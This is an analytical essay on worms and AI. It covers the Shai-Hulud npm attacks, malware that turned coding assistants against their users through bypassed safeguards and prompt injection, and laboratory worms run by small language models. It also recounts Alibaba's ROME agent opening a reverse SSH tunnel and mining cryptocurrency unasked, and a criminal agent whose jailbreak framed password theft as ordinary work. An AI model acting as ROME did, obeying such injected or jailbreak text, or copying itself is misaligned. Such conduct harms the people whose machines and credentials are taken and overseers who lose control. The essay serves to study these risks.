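npm, short for Node Package Manager, is a public registry of code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Programmers publish pieces of code there as packages, and others build on them instead of writing their own. Most packages rely on further packages, so someone who installs one may receive dozens, nearly all by strangers. To publish a new version, a package's maintainer can use a token, a string of characters that works much like a password. A package can also run a script on the computer that installs it.

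Anyone who steals a maintainer's npm token can publish under the maintainer's name, and whoever installs the new version runs the thief's code. According to an explanation quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the first Shai-Hulud used each token it found to copy itself into the 20 most popular packages the token gave access to and publish new versions. The security firm Aikido considered it a true worm because it did not depend on a single infected package to spread.

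*Stories from the SOC* (Judd and Nahorney, 2025) traces the whole cycle in a version from November 2025. The worm's author decided every step in advance. When a programmer installs an infected package, a script starts before the installation finishes. It searches the computer for tokens and passwords, partly with TruffleHog, an ordinary security tool for finding secrets left in files. It posts what it finds in a public repository (a project folder) on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. It then looks up the victim's other packages on npm, adds itself to them, raises their version numbers and publishes them. The next person to install one of those packages restarts the cycle.

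Whether the worm grows or dies out depends on how many other maintainers each infected maintainer passes it to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it infects 20 packages per maintainer, and each package has a 10% chance of reaching another maintainer before npm removes it. Each maintainer then passes the worm to two others on average, so a single infected maintainer leads to 32 new ones in the fifth round. If npm removed infected packages fast enough to cut the chance to 2%, each maintainer would pass it to only 0.4 others on average, and the worm would die out. The break-even chance is 5%. Aikido reported that the November version could infect up to 100 packages, which in this model lowers the break-even chance to 1%. The real effect was probably smaller, since few maintainers have 100 packages and their less popular packages reach fewer people.

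### Six waves

Counts of infected packages vary widely. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the first wave at over 500. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), issued the same day by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, put it at over 180. In November, Phoenix Security's *Shai Hulud* listed 198 confirmed and 410 possible packages while the wave was still under way. Judd and Nahorney later wrote of "hundreds".

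The campaign resumed in April 2026 with four packages from the business software company SAP, according to *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that over 170 packages were affected on 11 May, some of them on PyPI, Python's package registry. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a second wave that month.

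According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, the August wave began with the maintainer of keyv, a data storage library that had over 600 million downloads the month before. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports Microsoft's count of over 400 packages and Aikido's of at least 868. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* reports 2,225 infected versions, and one package can have several.

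| Wave | Where it began, or its name | Packages infected | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A package called tinycolor | Over 500 | CISA |
| November 2025 | "The Second Coming" | Hundreds | Judd and Nahorney |
| 29 April 2026 | SAP | 4 | *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack | Over 170, including some on PyPI | SecurityWeek |
| Later in May 2026 | Second May wave | More in a single hour than any earlier wave | Unit 42 |
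| 4 August 2026 | keyv ("ChainDrop") | Over 400 | Microsoft, in CPO Magazine |

It is less clear than with PlugX that the operators lost control. They presumably wanted Shai-Hulud to spread, and Judd and Nahorney found that the November version enrolled each infected machine in a GitHub service, which let the attackers run commands on the machine by posting in a discussion. Some of the copying did fail. Aikido found that several packages contained the loader but not the worm, so they could not have passed it on.

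Akamai reported that the worm's source code appeared on GitHub on 12 May 2026. This made the operators' control much weaker. Unit 42 attributes both May waves to a group called TeamPCP, but adds that copycats had already begun to use the code. Arresting the group would therefore no longer be enough to end the worm.

Some versions are also dangerous to stop. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes one from October 2026 that deletes the user's entire home folder if someone revokes the stolen GitHub tokens, which is normally a security team's first step. If an AI agent deleted files in response to such a step, people might well take it for self-preservation, one of the properties that Uuk and colleagues considered relevant to loss of control. The worm does it because somebody wrote that rule into its code. Evidence that an AI system resists shutdown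 therefore needs to rule out that a person told it to.

### An attack that used AI and did not copy itself

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with 4.6 million weekly downloads (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The malware looked for AI coding assistants on the victim's computer, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. According to the security company Snyk, it started them with settings that bypassed their safeguards and had them search for sensitive files. The malware did not publish itself into the victim's other packages, so it could reach only people who installed Nx.

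The AI Incident Database lists this attack as incident 1210, *Malicious Nx npm Packages Reportedly Weaponize AI Coding Agents for Data Exfiltration*. It dates the incident to 21 August, but the Snyk report it cites dates the malicious releases to 26 and 27 August, when they stayed online for about five hours and 20 minutes. Its list of AI systems allegedly involved includes GitHub and npm, although they are services for storing and distributing code. The machine classifier that uses MIT's scheme labels the incident as unintentional and caused mainly by AI, although attackers planned the theft. Filtering the database for accidents caused by AI would therefore return the Nx attack.

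The strongest reason to include the Nx record in the database is that coding assistants did some of the searching. It is doubtful that this passes the but-for test, because the theft might have succeeded without them. The Shai-Hulud worm is close to an experiment on this question, because it found credentials by fixed rules and harmed far more projects. Aikido linked it to the Nx attackers and noted that both programs posted stolen credentials publicly on GitHub. The assistants may have found files that a fixed search would have missed, so an editor can reasonably count them as contributing, but most of the harm from Nx would probably have happened anyway.

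The Nx attack is evidence about whether coding assistants will carry out a stranger's instructions, and Anthropic, Google and Amazon could act on it by making their assistants' safeguards harder to switch off. Shai-Hulud is evidence about how quickly a program can spread when each victim can publish packages that many other people use. That matters to anyone who gives AI agents publishing rights, since an agent that misused a token could reach the same users. Neither attack is evidence that AI systems develop goals of their own. The assistants on the Nx victims' machines were following the attacker's instructions.

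Attackers combined the two methods within six months. SANDWORM_MODE, which researchers disclosed on 20 February 2026, came in at least 19 packages, according to Hive Pro. Endor Labs found that it could spread itself across npm and GitHub and also installed a fake tool in coding assistants. The tool used hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection, to trick the assistant into reading the user's keys and sending them out. The AI helped steal the keys, but the worm seems to have copied itself through ordinary automation, which makes it different from a worm that calls a language model to choose its attacks.

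### What the databases recorded

The AI Incident Database's *npm registry* page, which lists incidents allegedly involving npm, had two entries on 2 December 2026. One was Nx. The other, incident 1680, concerns Cline, a coding assistant that used Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Someone reportedly used prompt injection against that system while obtaining publishing credentials, and then released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed the agent software OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

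So the database has a record of an attack that installed unwanted but apparently harmless software, while its npm page doesn't list Shai-Hulud, a worm that by Aikido's count left stolen credentials in some 26,000 public repositories in November 2025 alone. An editor could have filed Shai-Hulud without linking it to npm, but under the 2026 rules there would have been little reason to file it at all. SANDWORM_MODE is also missing from the page. If an editor could find evidence of actual theft, there was a stronger case for including it than Nx, because it both replicated and manipulated AI systems.

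The OECD's monitor appears to have no entry under the name Shai-Hulud for any of the six waves. It does have an entry titled *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials*, about a campaign that distributed just over 34 malicious packages through npm and two other registries. TrapDoor used prompt injection against the AI assistants Claude and Cursor, and the entry's machine-written reason for including it is that the malware hijacked them. That reason is sound and unrelated to the size of the attack. Most of the Shai-Hulud waves were several times larger.

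The connection to AI is weaker in another entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026). The malware was an ordinary malicious npm package, and Claude Opus had co-written the change that added it to a trading program. Human programmers also install malicious packages, which is how Shai-Hulud spread. But an AI system made the mistake here, and that could be informative if somebody compared how often models and people make it.

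### When the worm reached AI companies

In May 2026 Shai-Hulud infected AI companies' own packages and devices. This outbreak began with TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that 84 malicious files went out across 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. TanStack builds and releases each new version through a pipeline of automated steps. The attackers submitted code from their own copy of the project, and a misconfiguration let it run inside the pipeline. There it planted files for a later step to use and took a short-lived publishing token from the computer's memory, so the attackers didn't need to steal a maintainer's password. The infected packages carried valid certificates of origin because TanStack's real pipeline had published them.

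Within hours the worm had spread to packages from other companies, including the French AI developer Mistral. It also infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from some of the company's code repositories. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) called this a security issue and a supply chain attack, meaning an attack through software the victim gets from someone else. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) filed it under malware and quoted an OpenAI statement that used the same word. SecurityWeek put its story under the heading "Artificial Intelligence", but the story was about infected devices and stolen credentials.

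The OECD did label the theft from Mistral an AI incident. TeamPCP offered 450 of the company's repositories for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that attackers had contaminated one of its software kits but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) does not mention a worm. It uses the label because "the stolen data relates to AI model training and deployment", a reason that would not apply if the same worm had stolen a bank's source code.

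The monitor had treated two earlier attacks in the same way, neither of them by Shai-Hulud. In March 2026, attackers poisoned LiteLLM, a Python package that passes requests from programs to language models. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) treats the attack as an AI matter because the package is "part of the AI ecosystem". A second entry on the same attack, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), was recorded in August and calls LiteLLM itself an AI system. The other attack was on Axios, a general-purpose programming tool that OpenAI used to make its Mac applications. OECD's *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026) classifies it as an AI hazard, although no AI took part in the attack.

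| Event | Copied itself? | Did a language model take part? | Record as an AI event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | No | Yes | AI Incident Database, as misuse of coding assistants |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not on the AI Incident Database's npm page |
| Cline, February 2026 | No | Yes | AI Incident Database, as an attack on a Claude-based system |
| TrapDoor | No sign of it | Yes | OECD, as hijacking of coding assistants |
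| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No | No | OECD, twice, as an attack on AI software |
| Axios, spring 2026 | No | No | OECD, as a hazard to OpenAI's users |
| Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Yes | No | OECD, as theft of Mistral's code |
| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025, August 2026 | Yes | No | None under the worm's name |

The April wave is harder to classify. *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* reports that the attackers used a coding assistant's GitHub access to add malicious code to a company's repository. They may have needed only the assistant's permissions, in which case a stolen password would have worked just as well. The worm's other links to AI were also superficial. In May it signed some of its changes with the name "claude", apparently to get them past reviewers, and it copied Claude Code's settings file.

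The August wave infected more packages than the one that began with TanStack, yet Muncaster (2026) headlined it as an npm worm in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) did find repositories with settings files that started the malware when someone opened the repository in Claude Code. The same method worked in VS Code, a conventional code editor, so the malware did not need a language model to interpret anything. OX Security compared copying a repository in 2026 to plugging in an unknown USB drive in the late 2000s, a comparison that makes the worm much more like PlugX than like a misbehaving AI.

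In these few articles and records, when people or classifiers began to treat Shai-Hulud as an AI story, they did so because of who the victims were. As a result, even readers who care only about AI companies can miss relevant information. The monitor lists the thefts from LiteLLM and Mistral as separate AI incidents, and someone who read only the Mistral entry would not learn that a worm had hit more than 100 other packages on the same day.

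### Whose job it is

CISA's alert does not mention AI. It advises organisations to check which packages they use, go back to versions from before 16 September 2025, replace all their developers' credentials and require phishing-resistant logins. This was sensible advice against a worm that spread using stolen tokens. It would have helped TanStack less, because the attackers there took the token from the pipeline as it ran.

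CERT/CC, the coordination centre that the US government set up after the Morris worm, referred npm users to GitHub's plan for security changes to its package systems. On 28 July 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, announced that npm would scan new packages for malware as they were published. The August wave began a week later. OX Security thinks the attackers had tested their code against the scanner, and the company found two infected packages that stayed available for three days. However, OX Security sells its own protection, and packages that a scanner blocks don't make the news. A failure in September is harder to excuse because, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, the scanner missed an exact copy of a worm that security companies had been detecting for months.

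VentureBeat (2026) criticized people who test AI models for safety. It described four incidents at or near OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within 50 days, including the LiteLLM attack and the May worm. It argued that three kinds of safety evaluation had never covered the pipelines these companies use to release software: the system cards that laboratories publish with new models, tests by government AI security institutes, and exercises in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

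The natural reply is that this is ordinary security work and belongs with security teams, since people who test whether a model will help someone build a weapon have no special skill at rolling out software updates. VentureBeat's own article supports much of this argument. It describes OpenAI as responding to "a build-pipeline breach, not a model-safety incident", and its recommended fixes, such as restricting install scripts and having a person check each release, would suit any software company. OpenAI had prepared stronger settings after the Axios attack, but they had not yet reached the two infected devices. The US Navy had the same problem with Microsoft's patch in 2003.

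The reply is right about who should do the work, but it answers only part of the complaint. Evaluators test one copy of a model, and customers could receive a different one. If attackers took over an AI company's pipeline as they took over TanStack's, they could send out a coding assistant with altered instructions and a valid certificate, and the published test results would still describe the original. In May, OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software. But evaluators who want their results to hold for the released product need to know that a security team has checked the pipeline. VentureBeat's main proposal goes little further than this, since it would have customers ask each AI company when it last tested its release pipeline and what the test covered.

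## Laboratory worms run by small language models

In June 2026, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge described a worm that, unlike any of the npm worms, needed a language model to spread. Neither that worm nor the smaller experiments that Anthropic published that October left the laboratory. Both are borderline cases, because their builders made malware and put an AI system inside it.

### Thirty-three machines in Toronto

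Guan and colleagues built their worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. Other software recorded what the model found out and gave it tools for acting on other machines. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as internet-connected devices, sent their queries to a machine that had the model. Because the worm didn't need an account with an AI company, no company could stop it by closing one.

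The test network was closed and simulated a company with 33 machines. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average it found a weakness on 31 machines, took full control of 23 and copied itself to 20, or about 62% of the network. In a couple of runs the copies reached a seventh generation.

It was slow for a worm. Each target required hundreds of queries to the model, so the worm took about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines rose fairly steadily at first instead of doubling, then levelled off as only the difficult machines remained.

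Only 44% of the model's attempts to break in succeeded, and in two thirds of the failures it had picked a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out. Other copies could try again, which made up for many of these failures. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of five 94% of the time. But about a quarter of the machines whose weakness the worm had found were still safe from it after a week, which suggests that the attempts were not independent.

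The 62% figure is not a forecast for a real company. Guan and colleagues put at least one weakness in every machine, installed no antivirus software, and let every machine reach all the others, which they call a worst case. But they left out anything that would help the worm hide, which a criminal would presumably add.

### What the model decided

Morris chose every method his worm could use to enter a machine. The Toronto worm examined each machine, guessed its weakness and tried something else if the guess was wrong. Michael Agee, an information technology professor who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that this adaptability was the main finding. The worm could also read published advisories, which let it exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Morris would have had to write and release a new version of his worm to exploit newly published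 flaws.

So the Toronto worm is more intelligent than Morris's in a fairly ordinary sense of the word. It also does better than Welchia on Kenton and colleagues' test, which defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. If one attack stopped working, the Toronto worm would switch to another. But it would presumably keep spreading even if every infection began to cost its builders money, because spreading was the task they had given it. It is still a tool in the sense that it can choose how to pursue its goal but its builders chose the goal.

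Copying was the part of the worm that relied least on the model's intelligence. The model kept making errors when installing the worm on new machines, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation, and the model served as a fallback when they failed. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. A worm that uses AI can thus depend on fairly conventional software to copy itself, which is the defining feature of a worm.

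The researchers kept the worm inside a virtual network controlled from outside the infected machines, and they built limits on its spread into the worm itself. The worm had no central machine that they could switch off to stop it. Guan and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the containment of such experiments and to require a kill switch, which Shoch and Hupp had included in their worm around 1980.

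### Television boxes and simulated devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, predicted in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. They based this on several separate experiments, and it is easy to attribute one experiment's results to another.

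The first was about hardware. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family among them, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. A token is a word or part of one, so a 100-word paragraph would take five to six minutes. The researchers split the model themselves, and it did not break into the boxes or copy itself to them.

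A single device of this kind can hold only a much weaker model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with as much memory as one of the TV boxes. In one evening's test with six prompts, the model ran quickly and followed most instructions, but when asked for a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced a command to switch that light on.

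In another experiment, a nine-billion-parameter model got a different model of similar size working on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Small models also did better at this kind of task when earlier copies had left notes for later ones. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Later copies of the Morris worm, by contrast, had no more information than the first.

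The experiment closest to a real worm used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. An AI worm started on one of them, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence.

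Two features of this test limit what it demonstrated. GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate eight-billion-parameter model rather than copying itself, as 华尔街见闻 explains, and critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. The devices also accepted connections without a password. Saxton quotes the researchers as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and reports that they consider the results an upper bound.

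| Experiment | What directed the work | What ended up on the machines | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm | A small open-weight model running on captured machines | The worm, plus the model where a machine could run it | 33 simulated company machines with planted weaknesses |
| Anthropic, TV boxes | The researchers | Pieces of a 26-billion-parameter model | 15 real boxes |
| Anthropic, unfamiliar hardware | A nine-billion-parameter model | A separate eight-billion-parameter model | Nine types of hardware |
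| Anthropic, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | A separate eight-billion-parameter model | Eight simulated devices with no password |

Even taken together, the Toronto and Anthropic tests don't show that a small model can both break into a machine and install a model there unaided. In the Toronto test, the model broke in, but tools written beforehand did most of the installing. In Anthropic's network, the way in was already open, and the difficult part was getting a model to run on the target machine.

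Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That seems plausible given how fast models have improved, but matching GLM-5.2 would only show that they can pass a test with no passwords.

The resulting worm would be slow and not very powerful. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. At three days per doubling, one device would become two million in about nine weeks, roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked TV boxes and other devices. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of some 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, according to 华尔街见闻. That is very little by the standards of an AI company. Zhou and Freeman worry that there would be "no centralized point to shut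 off", so the copies would be even harder to clean up than PlugX, which contacted a single address.

Other laboratories had tested parts of this before. Morris II, from 2024, was a prompt that made AI email assistants pass copies of it to one another. It spread through the assistants, whereas the Toronto worm used a model to attack other machines. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could make working copies of themselves, but not whether they could break into a varied network to do it. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, combined hacking with copying on computers with deliberately planted flaws. Euronews (2026) relayed a claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Success rates ranged from zero to 81% depending on the model, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer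 purely theoretical,' study finds*.

### How the databases classify a demonstration

The OECD's monitor lists the Toronto worm as an AI hazard. According to the machine-written explanation in *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat*, the worm used language models to devise its attacks and had harmed nobody, but could plausibly disrupt critical infrastructure. The explanation also mentions that the researchers acknowledged the risk of misuse.

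This explanation is better than the one the monitor gave for the Boeing 737 MAX, where almost any automated decision seemed to count as AI. In the Toronto worm, the harm would depend on something the model did. The word "plausibly" is less well supported, because the explanation does not address how far a result from a network without antivirus software carries over to a power station. The researchers' concern about misuse is some evidence of danger, but it does not show how large the danger is.

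Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, editors would normally give the worm a different label, "issue", because it is a proof of concept. The same should apply to Anthropic's and Palisade's tests, since they also stayed on the researchers' own machines. The two collections largely agree about what happened in Toronto, but a researcher who downloads only the incidents from either one will not find the worm.

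### Criminals' malware or runaway AI

Reporters also had to choose whether to treat these worms as malware or as AI, with fewer rules to guide them. Most coverage of the Toronto worm described it as a weapon. Scientific American introduced worms as a form of malware, mentioned AI companies' warnings about "bad actors", and told readers that this prototype would not infect any computers. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that the worm "might be unstoppable", but reported in the article that it moved more slowly than traditional worms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced the arrival of "self-sustaining AI viruses" in his newsletter (*Import AI 467*).

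Anthropic's experiments led to more stories about escape. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, opened with rogue AI agents, under a headline about worms that "Self-Replicate Beyond Control". In Fortune, Nolan also wrote of "rogue AI" and explained that people cannot easily find or switch off copies running in unknown places. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) also reported near the top that such a program is difficult to shut down.

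There were exceptions. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), described the same research as a warning about "self-replicating malware". Engadget's summary of Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems", which is close to the view that such a worm belongs in the same history as the Morris worm.

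Some outlets described what had happened more carefully than others. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers* (2026), a Reuters story, noted in its summary that Anthropic had removed some security steps. The headline of Гоменюк (2026), *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства*, translates from Russian as "Anthropic's self-replicating AI worm infected and used smart devices", but the worm infected only simulated devices, not the real TV boxes.

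The difference between the two sets of articles probably starts with the researchers, though there are too few articles to be a proper sample. Guan and colleagues write about attackers, defenders and what each infection costs. Zhou and Freeman place their work under "autonomous replication and adaptation", the AI safety field's term for a model that deploys and spreads itself without human control. Reporters seem to have followed the researchers' vocabulary. The technical difference would not explain the coverage, since the Toronto worm ran on the machines it captured and was in that respect closer to a runaway program than anything Anthropic tested.

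### The case for worrying about people

Several security specialists thought that talk of AI escaping overlooked the real danger, which was people using AI. Live Science reported their views on the Palisade tests under the heading "We should worry about other people, not AI". One of them, Watkins, considered attackers who use AI a more immediate problem than rogue systems roaming the internet. Moving a large model would also probably attract attention, because it would send hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network.

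The Toronto worm avoids the objection about size because its model fits on one GPU, but that model is weaker and fails at more than half its break-ins. The objection about monitoring still applies. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The Toronto network had no such monitoring either. Guan and colleagues reply that these limits apply to their prototype and not to the whole class of threat. That is a reasonable answer about the coding errors, because better models make fewer of them, but it is still a guess about how such worms would do against a well-defended network.

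Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic more harshly. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", because the researchers' own software launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without a login (Nolan). The missing login weakens the claim that the programs are able to spread, as Zhou and Freeman accept. The instruction to spread weakens that claim less, because a criminal would give the same instruction. It is a stronger objection to treating the experiment as evidence that an AI system would decide to spread by itself.

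The Toronto researchers mostly side with the specialists on who would be to blame. Their main concern is that a worm running on stolen machines tailors its attack to each victim, which used to require expensive experts, at no additional cost to its owner. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts who put the possible damage from such worms in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, emphasised control instead, telling The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

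The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a person can release a worm deliberately and then be unable to stop it, as Morris was. PlugX went on spreading after the spies who released it had gone. "Worry about people" is good advice about how an AI worm would probably begin, but it is little help in stopping one, since police who caught the author might still have to deal with the copies.

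### The same worm without a model

The Toronto worm infected about 20 virtual machines per run and harmed nobody, but it is on the OECD's list of AI hazards. Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of real software packages when it first broke out in September 2025, yet it appears to have no entry there under its own name. The OECD's monitor listed the less damaging of the two because it ran on a small language model.

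There is a good argument for calling the worm built by Guan and colleagues AI. If a worm with a long fixed list of attacks had reached the same 20 machines, nobody would have called it AI. But when new flaws became public over the next month, the fixed worm could not use them until its author added them, whereas the worm with a model could read about them and try to exploit them. Defenders who have always stopped worms by closing a known set of holes need to know about this difference, and using the AI label helps to alert them.

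But the label is much less useful to someone who wants to know how to stop a program that copies itself. Either worm would leave 20 machines to clean and no central way to shut it down, and the researchers would have had the same reasons to build a sealed network. The fixed worm would be just as informative about stopping such programs, but the OECD's monitor would very probably have no record of it.

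These experiments are not evidence about unintended goals either, even though the worms used language models. The Toronto worm and the one in Anthropic's simulated network spread because people had told them to, so they would have done much the same whether or not intelligent systems tend to develop their own goals. Researchers studying that tendency would need cases in which an AI agent took over machines or resources that nobody had asked it to take.

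## AI agents that mined cryptocurrency or broke into servers

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained an AI agent called ROME. During training, the agent used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Mining earns coins through huge amounts of calculation, so criminals often install mining software on other people's servers and leave the owners to pay for the computing. The team therefore had good reason to suspect an ordinary break-in at first. In two other incidents in 2026, AI agents also acted like malware, or tried to. Criminals built one agent to break into servers and mine cryptocurrency on them, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

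### A firewall alert at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, describes the episode. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining. The staff treated this as "a conventional security incident" and considered two explanations, a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic and an intruder.

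The team changed their minds because the violations recurred at irregular times in several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. Its instructions had not mentioned mining, and its tasks did not require it.

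The repetition was important because a single coincidence is weak evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent was running code half of the time. Alerts caused by an unconnected intruder would then coincide with the agent's activity half of the time by chance, so one overlap favours the agent over the intruder as the cause by a factor of only 2. Ten overlaps in ten alerts would favour it by a factor of 1,024. The team did not say how many alerts there were.

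The timing alone would not show whether the agent started the miner itself or installed a poisoned package. An agent that installs software for a task can pick up such a package, as human programmers did with Shai-Hulud, and a miner hidden in it would start just when the agent ran code. Someone reading the commands in the model's logs could tell the two cases apart. The team wrote that the agent itself set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside computer get back in past the firewall. The team's account of the mining is less specific and omits the commands, so outsiders have to rely on the team's reading of them.

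If the alerts had come only once, the staff could easily have blamed malware, tightened the firewall, changed the passwords and recorded an external compromise. Those measures would probably have stopped the mining whatever its source, so nothing would have contradicted the wrong diagnosis. The team was also lucky to have both the security alerts and the model's logs. When a small company trains an agent on rented servers, the cloud provider may see suspicious traffic while only the customer has the model's logs, and neither has much reason to suggest comparing them.

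The team called the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. But the team also wrote that the tasks did not require them, so it is unclear what goal they served. The agent may have been reproducing commands that were common in its training text. ROME's behaviour is therefore some evidence that training can produce harmful actions nobody requested, and weaker evidence that the agent was seeking money or computing power for a purpose of its own.

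The episode takes up part of a section on preparing safety data in a long paper about training. The team grouped it under "general-security issues", a category that includes staying within limits set by people. In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that an agent had gone "rogue" and started a "side hustle". By then, the event had also been treated as a suspected intrusion and as a training problem.

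### The agent in "Skynet mode"

The second agent belonged to criminals. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec was running a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an AI service left open to the internet. Somebody mistook it for a real service and sent it a complete set of instructions for an attack. Symantec's researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar described the instructions in a report on 21 October, which was the source of the later "Skynet" headlines. Poireault (2026) summarised the report the same day in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

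The agent looks for unprotected language models. It uses one to plan break-ins, while the model's owner pays for the computing, and carries out the plan with about 74 tools. It is close to the kind of agent that *Personality self-replicators* warned about, since its instructions are small and the model runs elsewhere. But its reported instructions were to spread mining software, and there is no sign that it copied itself.

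According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the operators gave the name "Skynet" to one directive, which told the model to run its tools without asking permission and to keep finding and infecting targets. The name comes from the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, but this figure is a limit, not the number of steps it took.

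Symantec observed much less. The decoy received the instructions but ran none of them. A day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a script. The script was written to install a common mining program and seemed to be aimed at camera servers. Antipov (2026) noted in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in at a real target. The captured history contained three earlier attempts, all on a legitimate training site, where the agent found nothing it could exploit. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but they came from tens of thousands of addresses, so the total does not measure this agent's activity.

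Some headlines implied that an AI had broken free. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent "recruiting other agents". The Russian headline of Antipov (2026), *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд*, claims that neural networks have begun to form gangs and hack everything without people's help, but the article's summary line attributes the scheme to criminals.

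Calling the agent "rogue" gets its relationship with its operators backwards, because a model that disobeyed them would have refused to attack anyone. The operators expected commercial models to refuse, so they added a jailbreak, text meant to talk a model out of its safeguards. The jailbreak described reading other people's passwords as ordinary development work and told the model it was a devoted companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

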